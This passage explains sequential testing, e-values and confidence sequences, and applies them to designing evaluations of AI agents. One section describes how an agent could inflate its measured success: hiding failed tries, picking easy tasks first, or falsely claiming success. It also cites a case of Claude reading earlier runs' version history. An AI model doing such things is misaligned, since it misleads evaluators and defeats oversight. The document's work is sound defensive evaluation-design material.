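If the evaluator always stakes a fraction f and the agent's true success rate is p, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

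g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per run. Reaching £20 takes about ln(20)/g runs on average, or slightly more, because the last success usually carries the money past the target.

| True success rate | Runs needed, staking 20% | Staking 50% | Staking 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 149 | Money shrinks | Money shrinks |
| 75% | 37 | 23 | 78 |
| 90% | 21 | 10 | 8 |

The best stake is 2p − 1, so an evaluator who expects a 75% success rate should stake half. But if the true rate is only 60%, staking half will lose money in the long run even though the sceptic's claim is false. The evaluator might still reach the £20 needed to reject the claim through early luck, but probably never will.

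The logarithm matters because the winnings multiply. Staking everything gives the highest average winnings when the agent is better than a coin, but most of that average comes from rare unbroken streaks of successes. A single failure reduces the money to zero, where it stays whatever the later results. An ordinary test at the 5% level amounts to a bet of this kind, which pays £20 if the result is significant and nothing otherwise.

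Evaluators usually don't know the true success rate. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, by Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, describes two ways to deal with this. One is the plug-in method, which estimates the rate from the earlier runs and uses the estimate to set the next stake. The estimate needs some smoothing, because otherwise an agent that succeeded in its first three runs would lead to a stake of 100% on the fourth.

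The mixture method divides the original £1 among many bets with different stakes and adds up the results. If the evaluator spreads the money evenly over all stakes from zero to one, 11 successes and 2 failures turn it into about £14.9. That isn't enough to reject the claim, whereas staking half each time gave £21.6. Half happened to be a good stake for these results, so the mixture does worse here, but it also works when the agent succeeds 60% or 95% of the time.

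Van Meer and Koning found a similar trade-off in simulations of tests for whether a policy had an effect. Their anytime-valid tests could detect an effect earlier than a test designed for the final date, but were slightly less likely to detect it by that date. This loss was smaller when the researchers had a good idea of the size of the effect.

### Intervals for every sample size

Evaluators usually want to know what an agent's success rate is, not just whether it exceeds 50%. The usual method for computing a 95% confidence interval captures the true value 95% of the time if the sample size is fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An evaluator can therefore watch the interval narrow and stop when it is narrow enough or excludes a value of interest.

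Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a simple way to construct one. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For a fixed number of runs n and an error rate δ, the interval extends on each side of the measured success rate by

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, this half-width is about 0.14. An agent with 70 successes would have an interval from 56% to 84%.

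To cover every sample size, the method divides the 5% error among all of them. Sample size n gets the share

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

which replaces δ in the formula. The numbers 1/n² add up to π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. The chance that at least one interval misses the true value is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most 5%.

| Runs | Half-width, sample size fixed in advance | Half-width, valid at every sample size |
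|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.034 |

The interval for 70 successes in 100 runs now extends from 44% to 96%. Some extra width is unavoidable, because someone who keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval as runs accumulate will eventually see one that excludes the true success rate, just as repeated significance tests eventually produce a false positive.

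But this construction gives wider intervals than necessary. It treats the intervals after 100 and 101 runs as two separate chances to be wrong, although they share almost all their data. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) uses stitching, which covers a whole block of neighbouring sample sizes with one share of the allowed error. The paper also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper bound.

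Betting offers another route, which *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed. The evaluator bets separately against every possible success rate m. If x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each run multiplies the money in that bet by

1 + λ(x − m),

where λ sets the stake and may depend on earlier runs. If m is the true rate, the average multiplier is 1, and Ville's inequality gives the bet at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The confidence sequence consists of all the values of m whose bets are still below £20.

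One version of this averages the likelihood ratios that compare m with every success rate from 0 to 1, giving each rate equal weight. For 50 successes in 100 runs, it gives an interval of about 34% to 66%, or a half-width of 0.155. That is much closer to the 0.14 for a fixed sample than to 0.26, but still wider than the best fixed-sample intervals, which have a half-width of about 0.10 here.

The betting interval also gets narrower when the results vary less. For 90 successes in 100 runs, the same mixture gives 77% to 97%, while the simple Hoeffding version gives 64% to 100%. In Asiaee's experiments on explanations of how neural networks work, betting sequences reduced the work needed to confirm a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

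### From Ville to the e-value

In 1939, Ville published his inequality as a theorem that a gambler who starts with one unit of money has little chance of winning everything the casino owns. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, the study of tests in which the data collected so far determine when to stop. In his best-known test, the tester updates a likelihood ratio as data arrive and stops when it is high enough to reject a hypothesis or low enough to accept it.

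Herbert Robbins, who also analysed the Chow-Robbins game, later worked with Donald Darling and others on confidence sequences, and they developed tests that continue until they reject a false hypothesis. According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas remained a niche until around 2017, when interest grew rapidly. By then, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games, and Peter Grünwald, Aaditya Ramdas and others extended the approach to a wide range of tests. The term "e-value" is only a few years old.

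Part of the motivation for these methods was that warnings against peeking at data hadn't worked. In 1940, William Feller noticed that researchers studying extrasensory perception were sampling until they got a significant result. About seven decades later, in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. A researcher who led a famous study on "power posing", and later disavowed it, recalled that her team had tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then seven, then five, checking the effect along the way. She wrote that this "seemed like saving money" at the time.

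### The dispute over Bayesian inference

Many Bayesian statisticians argue that optional stopping does not invalidate their methods. A Bayesian starts with prior odds, which express how plausible one hypothesis seems relative to another before the data arrive. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

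For success rates of 75% and 50%, the Bayes factor after 11 successes and 2 failures is 21.6, the same as the evaluator's money. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now consider 75% to be 21.6 times as likely as 50%. The stopping rule doesn't change this figure. Because the rule depends only on results the evaluator has already seen, it affects the probability of the data equally under both rates and cancels out of their ratio.

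*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) illustrates this with simulations. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with no true effect and 20,000 with a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations, and looked at those where the posterior odds were about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect. Of these, 3,072 came from the experiments with no effect and 858 from the others. That is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which matches the posterior odds to within the error of the simulation.

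Rouder then ran each experiment until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. The posterior odds still matched the actual frequencies. They also matched in simulations that stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, a rule that raised the ordinary test's false positive rate to 11.5%.

Sanborn and Hills, in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, argued that the choice of stopping rule can greatly increase a researcher's chance of finding the evidence they want. Rouder's own simulations include such a case. The two hypotheses were a small positive effect and an equally small negative one, but the true effect was zero. When sampling stopped at 10-to-1 odds for the positive effect, an experiment was twice as likely to reach those odds as to reach 10-to-1 odds for the negative one. Rouder replied that the problem lay in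 the hypotheses, since the odds mean little when both are badly wrong. That is true, but a researcher may not know that both are wrong.

The more serious objection concerns the prior. A hypothesis such as "the drug has some effect" covers many possible effects, and a Bayesian has to say how likely each one is before seeing the data. Rouder's simulations of this case drew a new true effect from the prior for every experiment, so they showed only that the odds are right on average over the prior.

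In the two-try coin example, tossing stops at the first success or after two tries. A Bayesian who considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely estimates the rate as (successes + 1)/(tries + 2). Averaged over all those rates, this estimate is exactly right, but for a coin whose true rate is 50%, it averages 52.1%. It would average 50% if the coin were always tossed twice.

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) shows this kind of error in a popular Bayesian test. De Heide and Grünwald simulated an experiment on whether a new fertiliser makes wheat grow taller, using a standard default prior for the effect size but fixing the true effect at one plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. With a fixed sample size, the posterior odds were slightly inaccurate. When sampling stopped at 10-to-1 odds, they were much less accurate, and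 they exaggerated the evidence in experiments that stopped early.

Rouder's defence works for people who really believe their priors, but de Heide and Grünwald doubt that many do. In their example, the default prior gives a more than one-in-20 chance that a fertiliser will add at least six metres to corn that normally grows to two. Another common prior, for the bias of a coin, makes extreme biases about ten times as likely as nearly fair coins. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians about this prior, and most were willing to use it in a test but said they wouldn't accept a bet based on those odds.

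Some default priors depend on the sample size or the stopping rule. If a researcher plans an experiment with 40 plants but looks at the results after 23, it is unclear whether to use the prior for 40 or the one for 23. The claim that the stopping rule doesn't matter does not hold for these priors, because the rule can affect the prior itself.

The two approaches partly overlap. If the hypothesis under test specifies a single success rate, such as exactly 50%, a Bayes factor against it with a fixed prior is also an e-process. Rejecting the hypothesis when the Bayes factor reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5% under any stopping rule. This guarantee generally doesn't hold when the hypothesis covers several possibilities, although the Bayesian test in the wheat example is one exception.

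Much of the dispute is about which guarantee a researcher wants. Posterior odds are accurate on average over the situations the prior describes, while Ville's inequality limits the error rate for every success rate the sceptic's claim allows. The second guarantee is more useful for a published evaluation because it holds even for readers who don't share the evaluator's prior.

### The measured rate is still biased

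Ville's inequality keeps the test and the confidence sequence valid whenever the evaluator stops, but the raw success rate at that point can still be biased. An evaluator who stakes half their money on each run and stops on reaching £20 will do so after 8 successes in 8 runs, 10 in 11, 11 in 13, 13 in 16 and so on. Any evaluation that stops this way within 30 runs will show a success rate of at least 73%. If the agent's true rate is 70%, all of these evaluations will overstate it, even though the evaluator is right to reject the claim that the true rate is at most 50%.

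As in the coin games, averaging over many such evaluations doesn't remove the bias, even if the average includes those that hit a maximum number of runs without reaching £20.

The evaluator should therefore report a confidence sequence along with the raw rate. After 11 successes in 13 runs, the raw rate is 85%, but the interval from the even mixture of likelihood ratios extends from 45% to 99%. The original bet rejected 50%, but this interval includes it because it also guards against overestimating the agent's failure rate and doesn't rely on a well-chosen stake. Thirteen runs can be enough to show that an agent succeeds more than half the time, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

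## Sequential methods in AI evaluation and their limits

An evaluator can save time and money by ending a single run early or by stopping a series of runs before the agent has attempted every task. The agent usually ends its own runs, but the harness can also cut them off.

The evaluator normally controls the series of runs. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes how this works in Inspect. Before each new run, a rule written by the evaluator can skip it based on the scores so far, and the log lists every run skipped this way.

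Agents don't always act on their own judgement, which is one reason to give the harness control over when a run ends. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), language models searched for information with tools. They recognised useless results but usually kept searching, even when their instructions included a rule for stopping. The search ended when the harness enforced a limit on useless results in a row. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the best current agents.

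### Ending a run that will probably fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives the harness a rule for ending a run when the run will probably fail. The rule uses a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step. In some experiments, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success after every tool call.

Ending a run when its score gets too low can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even if the scores are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. If both scores are right, 100,000 runs will include about 495 successes with the low score and 500 with the high one. A rule that ends every low-scoring run will therefore end about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

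E-valuator instead tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. A false alarm means ending a run that would have succeeded, and the evaluator sets the maximum false alarm rate, α.

The evaluator first collects a few hundred finished runs, with the verifier's scores and a label showing whether each final answer was correct. For each step, a simple statistical model learns to estimate the chance of success, f, from the scores so far. If π is the share of these calibration runs that succeeded, then

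M = (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π).

M is a density ratio that measures how much more probable the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. Suppose 60% of the calibration runs succeeded, and a new run has an estimated 10% chance of success given its scores. Then M is 0.9/0.1 × 0.6/0.4, or 13.5.

If the estimates are exact, M is an e-process, so by Ville's inequality the chance that M ever reaches 1/α in a run that would succeed is at most α. With α = 0.1, the harness ends a run when M reaches 10, so it would end this one. It can check M after every step without raising the false alarm rate above 10%.

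The estimates of M aren't exact, and most runs are too short to need protection over an unlimited number of steps. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a second threshold. They set aside some calibration runs, record the highest M that each successful one reached, and choose a threshold that at most a share α of successful runs should exceed. They add a safety margin because the number of runs is limited. This threshold works even if the estimates of M are poor, except for a small chance, chosen by the evaluator, that the calibration runs were misleading.

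The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a maximum false alarm rate of 50%.

| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier score | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, threshold of 1/α | 21% | 62% |
| E-valuator, threshold from calibration runs | 48% | 81% |

Both versions of E-valuator stayed below the limit, while using the verifier's score alone did not. But 50% is a high limit, and a user would lose many good answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ending the flagged runs saved 19% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 58% to 50%, a loss of about one in seven successes. Rules based on the verifier's score alone needed more than 95% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy.

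The guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate requires calibration runs that resemble the new ones. With only 50 calibration runs, the rate sometimes exceeded the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues also warn that restarting flagged runs may break the method's assumptions.

A run that E-valuator lets through can still fail. Suppose 60 of 100 runs would succeed, and the rates in the last row of the table apply. About 31 successes and eight failures will get through, so about a fifth of the runs that get through will be failures. An evaluator who counts every one of those runs as a success will overstate their success rate.

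### Ending a poker match

When two agents play poker against each other, luck can hide a difference in skill for thousands of hands. The poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days, a number fixed before the match. Language model agents can cost between 7 and 30 cents a hand, so stopping as soon as the result is clear could save a lot of money.

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with AIVAT, an existing correction for luck. For random events with known odds, such as the deal in poker, AIVAT estimates how much each possible outcome is worth to the agent. It then subtracts the value of the actual outcome from the agent's winnings and adds the average value of all possible outcomes. For example, if an agent is dealt a pair of aces worth an estimated eight big blinds (the big blind is a forced bet used as a unit) and the average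 hand is worth nothing, AIVAT subtracts eight big blinds from the agent's winnings.

The corrections average zero over the known odds, so wrong value estimates remove less of the luck but don't bias the result. The estimates can improve during the match, as long as those used for each hand come only from earlier hands.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 71,439 hands played by 15 set-ups of language model agents. The correction for luck reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. Without it, an evaluator would need a median of 74 times as many hands to measure average winnings to within one big blind per hand. Both counts use a confidence sequence, so the difference comes from removing luck.

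The 74-fold saving depends on an approximate confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only as the number of hands becomes very large. In tests on the corrected results, it produced false positives 12.4% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. An exact version had almost no false positives, but the saving fell to 1.37-fold.

The exact version is slow because it has to allow for the largest possible result. If a hand can win or lose at most B, then after t hands the interval extends on each side by at least

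4B ln(2/α) / t.

Here B is 200 big blinds, so with α = 0.05 the evaluator needs at least 2,951 hands for a precision of one big blind, however little the results vary. Li and colleagues have not proved that the corrected results stay within 200 big blinds, so the exact version's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those results. They did prove a limit for Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game, so the guarantee holds in full there.

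Even the approximate version produces far fewer false positives than repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 matches with no real effect and checked the results after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th. The ordinary 95% interval gave a false positive in 61% of matches, compared with 10.4% for the approximate sequence.

### Asking only some of the questions

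The odds of solving a task in a coding benchmark aren't known in advance, but evaluators can use the results of earlier models to predict which tasks a new model will solve. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) used such predictions to choose informative questions from a fixed set. Its confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions is decided in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) developed a confidence sequence for the same problem, which lets the evaluator stop at any time.

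The aim is to estimate the model's average success rate on all N questions without asking them all. Let p̂ᵢ be the predicted chance of success on question i. The evaluator draws the next question at random, with a probability qᵢ for each question that is set before seeing the answer. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate from that question is

average prediction + (z − p̂ᵢ) / (N × qᵢ).

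Suppose there are four questions, with predictions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The average prediction is 0.7. The model would answer the first three correctly and the fourth wrongly, so its true success rate is 0.75. The evaluator is less sure about the last two questions and draws each of them with probability 3/8, and each of the first two with probability 1/8.

| Question | Prediction | Result | Probability of being drawn | Estimate |
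|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Correct | 1/8 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Correct | 1/8 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Correct | 3/8 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Wrong | 3/8 | 0.37 |

A single estimate can be far off or even exceed 1. But the average of the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.75, and it would be the same with any other predictions. Hsu and Shekhar then use the betting method to turn these estimates into a confidence sequence.

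Choosing questions cleverly doesn't always help. A question with a very small chance of selection can produce a huge estimate, so the evaluator has to bet cautiously and the interval narrows slowly. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, no way of choosing questions was always best, and giving every question the same chance was often competitive. The experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show how much the method would save on a real benchmark.

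*CELEUS* (2026) adds an allowance for the difference between a benchmark and the population of tasks it comes from. If the tasks are a random sample and the evaluator sets aside half of a 5% error rate for this, the allowance for 500 tasks is about 6.6 percentage points on each side. Running all 500 tasks wouldn't reduce this allowance. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces SERPANT, which extends e-processes to ranking several models by people's preferences between pairs of answers and limits the chance of any false claim about the ranking.

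### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

UK AISI's optstop tool, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), takes a Bayesian approach. It monitors a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the prior. The tool stops repeating a task, or stops running a whole group of tasks, once the interval is narrow enough. It can also stop if the interval is still wide but has almost stopped narrowing. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times as wide, because stopping too soon could miss a rare success.

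Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks repeated ten times. Optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. In one setting it stopped after 54 runs, so at least 146 of the 200 tasks never ran.

These comparisons show that stopping early barely changed the scores, but they don't show that the full scores were right. When the tool stops for precision, it guarantees that the interval is narrow, but not that it contains the true success rate as often as stated. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to limited data.

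Pilditch defends early stopping by arguing that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, but de Heide and Grünwald showed that the strength of this defence depends on the prior. A precision rule still depends on the results, even though it doesn't aim for a high score. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a lucky streak narrows the interval and makes an early stop more likely. The resulting bias seems small, since the average difference across the nine settings was 0.03 points.

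Optstop is therefore useful for saving money on routine evaluations, but an evaluator who needs a firm limit on the error rate should use a confidence sequence. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that evaluators first try the tool on finished evaluations, then have it report what it would have skipped while evaluations still run in full, and only then let it stop runs.

### When the party under test decides

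So far, the evaluator has chosen when to stop. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider the case where the party under test chooses instead. Their main example is a drug company that pays for a trial and can end it whenever it likes. The company may already know that its drug doesn't work, and the regulator rewards the company according to the results.

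The regulator wants a reward scheme under which a company with an ineffective drug can't make a profit on average. Chugg and colleagues prove that, when the reward is paid at the end, a scheme achieves this for every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

An AI developer could face a similar scheme. Suppose the developer pays £1 to enter its agent, and the evaluator makes the same bets as before against the claim that the agent succeeds at most half the time. The developer can stop at any time and collect the money. If the claim is true, the developer will get back at most £1 on average, even with private knowledge of the agent's weaknesses. The evaluator could instead offer a £20 prize if the £1 stake ever grows to £20. If the claim is true, the chance of paying the prize is at most one in 20 by Ville's inequality, so the expected cost is again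 at most £1.

An agent that controls only when a run stops therefore can't defeat these methods. But the reward in this scheme depends on the result of every trial, and an AI agent may also control which results the evaluator sees.

### How an agent can still mislead the evaluator

Suppose the evaluator makes the same bets, staking half of the money on each try, and rejects the claim on reaching £20. An agent can cause a wrong rejection by hiding failed tries. Suppose its true success rate is 50%, and it succeeds in eight of 16 tries. If the harness records every try, the evaluator ends up with 1.5⁸ × 0.5⁸, or about 10p. If the agent leaves out the failures, the evaluator ends up with 1.5⁸, or about £25.6, and wrongly rejects the claim. Hiding only some of the failures can also work. If the agent can retry each failed task once and only the final result is recorded, its recorded success rate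 rises to 75%, and the evaluator reaches £20 after about 23 recorded tasks on average. Leaving out tries at random wouldn't cause this bias.

An agent that chooses its next task can make the bet reach £20 even if it reports every result. Suppose it solves 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 10% of the hard half, so its average success rate is 50%. If it starts with the easy tasks, the bet will reach £20 after about ten of them. The evaluator can conclude that the agent had a better than even chance on those tasks, but not that it would solve more than half of the benchmark. The order matters only because the evaluation stops before the agent reaches the hard tasks.

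Hsu and Shekhar's method can correct for a preference for certain questions because the evaluator sets the probability of choosing each one. It can't correct for an agent's unknown preferences. Pilditch warns that optstop's decisions may be invalid if tasks are chosen in response to earlier results or if the model changes during the evaluation. Li and colleagues assume a fixed agent for a similar reason. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next and improves has no single success rate for the interval to contain.

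Finally, an agent that reports its own results can mislead the evaluator. Suppose it solves 40% of its tasks, reports all of those as solved, and falsely claims success on half of the rest, so that its claimed success rate is 70%. An evaluator who bets on these claims will reach £20 after about 40 tasks on average, and wrongly conclude that the agent succeeds more than half the time. After 1,000 tasks, the simple confidence sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality extends from about 60% to 80%, well above the true 40%.

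The same problem can affect E-valuator. If the labels on its calibration runs come from the agent's reports, the rule will learn to protect runs the agent reports as successful, whether or not they were.

An evaluator who knows how often the agent falsely claims success can correct for it. If the agent does so on at most half of its failures, a true success rate of 50% could produce a claimed rate of up to 75%. The evaluator should then bet against 75% instead of 50%, and a claimed rate of 70% would be no evidence that the agent solves more than half of its tasks. But measuring how often the agent makes false claims requires checking its work separately.

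## Evaluation designs that resist the inflation

Suppose a software company wants to know how often a coding agent would fix its bugs without help. The company has 130 old bug reports like the Sphinx one, each with an official fix and tests that expose the bug. It sets 30 aside for practice and evaluates the agent on the other 100, running it five times on each. The agent still decides when to stop, as it would in normal use, but it has no control over how the company counts the results.

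### Before the first run

The company preregisters its rules, meaning it writes them down before the agent sees any of the 100 tasks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of public AI institutes that includes those of the UK and the US, describes a strict version. Evaluators draft and approve both the experiments and the report of results before they start work with the model. The company can therefore draw up an empty results table and mark one row as the headline figure.

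This stops the company from choosing a flattering success rate, prompt or analysis afterwards, as researchers do when they p-hack. The drawback is that the company may discover halfway through that a rule was bad. It can still change the rule, but it has to report the change.

The 30 practice tasks are for choosing the prompt and the limits. NAAIMES calls tuning on the final evaluation data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. By that rule, a final set of 100 tasks would require at least 333 in total. But NAAIMES adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage, and 30 tasks are probably enough to choose a prompt and a token limit.

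Each run gets a fixed number of tokens and at most three submissions. The company can't extend a run or add more runs in response to the scores, so it can't stop when the success rate happens to be high. The limits cut off some runs that would have succeeded, and a low limit can lead the company to badly underestimate an agent on long tasks. So the company sets the token limit high enough that few practice runs reach it, and reports how many of the 500 real runs do.

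After each submission, the harness confirms only that the work was saved. Telling the agent which patches failed could raise the score, as similar feedback did on Humanity's Last Exam, but the company's engineers won't have that information when they use the agent. A company whose agent writes proofs for a proof checker should allow feedback, because its users would also have the checker's results.

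### Running and scoring

Every run starts in a fresh container. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. If files carry over, five runs of a task could amount to one long run with five attempts.

When a run ends, the harness copies the code to a place the agent can't reach and runs the hidden tests there. The harness also prompts the agent to report whether it solved the task, but the answer doesn't affect the score, so false claims like those in *τ²-Bench* can't inflate it.

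Tests take work to write well, and flawed ones can reject good patches. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. According to Anthropic, one problem was that the scorer expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After researchers fixed this and other errors and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic recommends first running a known solution through the scorer to confirm that the task is solvable and that the scorer accepts at least one right answer. The company already has an official fix for each bug, so this takes little extra work.

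Anthropic also recommends reading the records of many runs. These should include successful runs as well as failed ones, because correcting scoring errors in failed runs alone can only raise the success rate.

All 500 runs count, including those that reach a limit or end without a submission. This is the intention-to-treat rule from clinical trials, and it removes the temptation to explain away failures. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also mentions the risk that an evaluation may overestimate a model if the evaluator wrongly treats some failures as spurious. But under this rule, a broken network connection can lower the score. The company can allow repeats for a short list of technical faults, as long as the person who approves them can't see the score and the report gives the number of repeats.

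Even a reasonable rule for repeating runs can favour the agent. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single call to the model took 90 minutes. If long calls are more common in runs that are going badly, replacing the runs that contain them will raise the success rate. The effect is probably small if such calls are rare.

The harness saves every submission, every tool result and every version of the code. NAAIMES likewise tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the agent's interactions with its environment, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. The labels let an outsider check that the company didn't report a lucky debugging or development run as a final one. Storage is cheap, but scoring three submissions per run could mean 1,500 test runs, and scoring every version of the code could mean tens of thousands. The company might score every version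 for only a sample of runs.

### Four success rates from the same runs

The table shows what the company might find for two agents. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent | First submission correct | Final submission correct | Any submission correct | Claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 60% | 64% | 86% |
| B | 58% | 57% | 69% | 62% |

The headline figure is the result for the final submission, because that is the patch an engineer would receive. Agent A is slightly ahead on this measure and far ahead on claims, while agent B is ahead on the first submission and on any submission. A developer who could choose the measure after seeing the results could therefore make either agent the winner.

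The gap between the first and the final submission shows whether revising helps. Agent A gains six points from its revisions, while agent B loses one. The first column may understate what the agents would score with only one submission, because an agent that knows it can submit again may hand in its first version sooner, with less testing.

The gap between the success rate that counts any correct submission and the rate that counts only the final one shows how often an agent submitted a correct patch and then replaced it with a wrong one. This happened in 20 of agent A's runs and 60 of agent B's. The correct patches in those 60 runs don't help a user who gets only the last version, but the developer can learn from them that agent B needs a better way to choose among its own patches.

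Agent A's claimed success rate is 26 points above its real one. Agent B's is only five points too high, but this gap is harder to interpret because false claims of success and unclaimed successes partly cancel out. Suppose agent B claimed success in 50 of its 215 failed runs and did not claim it in 25 of its 285 successful ones. False claims then make up 10% of all its runs, twice the gap in the table. The company should therefore also report the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success. This share is 23% for agent B and, if agent A claimed all of its successes, 65% for agent A.

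The company can use the same logs to measure how the success rate depends on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting this relationship as a curve instead of a single figure, and comparing models at the same budget. The company can calculate the curve by scoring the latest submission at each token count.

### Intervals for repeated runs

Five runs of the same task are less informative than single runs of five different tasks. If the agent fixes a bug once, it will probably fix it again, so a confidence interval that treats the 500 runs as independent can be too narrow.

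A simple remedy is to calculate the agent's success rate on each task and treat each task as one observation. If s is the standard deviation of these rates and n is the number of tasks, the standard error is

s / √n.

Suppose agent A solved 40 tasks in all five runs, 20 tasks in three, 20 in two and 20 in none. That makes 300 successes in 500 runs, or 60%. The standard deviation of the task rates is 0.381, so the standard error is 3.8 percentage points and a 95% interval extends about 7.5 points on each side.

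This interval is for the agent's success rate on similar bugs, and it assumes that the 100 tasks are a random sample of them. If the company cares only about these 100 tasks, the only uncertainty is how the agent's results vary between runs. With k runs per task and a success rate of mᵢ on task i, the standard error is

√(Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (k − 1)) / n.

| Method | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
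|---|---|
| Treat all 500 runs as independent | 4.3 |
| Estimate success on similar tasks | 7.5 |
| Estimate success on these 100 tasks only | 3.0 |

The first method is wrong for both purposes here. It is too narrow for similar tasks and too wide for these ones.

Adding tasks reduces uncertainty more than adding runs per task. With one run of each task, the half-width for similar tasks would be about 9.6 points, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.8. If the company could find 500 different bugs and run each one once, the half-width would be about 4.3 points. But 500 bugs with reliable tests are expensive to collect, and single runs can't show how consistent an agent is on each task. Agent A, for example, solved 80% of the tasks at least once but only 40% every time.

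Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses five runs per task because two agents with the same success rate may fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

To compare the two agents, the company should subtract their success rates task by task and apply the first formula to the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the half-width is 5.9 points, so agent A's three-point lead could easily be luck. An eight-point lead would be convincing, even though the agents' separate intervals would overlap. Overlap is a poor test when both agents attempted the same tasks, because the separate intervals include variation from tasks that are hard for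 both, which the subtraction removes.

The US standards agency NIST proposes a more elaborate method in its report AI 800-3, which fits a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a statistical model of this kind. The simple formulas above need fewer assumptions and are enough for most comparisons.

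These intervals are valid only because the company fixed the number of runs in advance. If it wants to stop as soon as one agent is clearly ahead, it needs to use a confidence sequence and run the 100 tasks in random order.

### Evidence before stopping

The company's design lets the agent stop at any point and then measures the result. In other designs, a separate program or model decides when the run ends.

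*When May an Agent Stop?* describes evidence-carrying termination, which requires an agent to submit a certificate before it can stop. The certificate lists each part of the agent's answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that connects them. The harness keeps its own record of the tool results. For each task, someone also writes a contract specifying the required answers, the people, things and dates they must cover, and the allowed calculations.

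Suppose the task is to find how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. The agent's certificate gives the increase, cites one database result for each month and names subtraction as the calculation. A program then checks the certificate in several steps:

1. It checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool results.
2. It checks that every required answer is there.
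3. It looks up each cited result and checks that the tool call succeeded and covered the right shop and month.
4. It repeats the subtraction and compares the result with the agent's answer.

If any check fails, the agent has to continue and gets a code for the reason. The program doesn't have the correct answer, so the agent learns from a rejection that its evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, not that a different answer would score.

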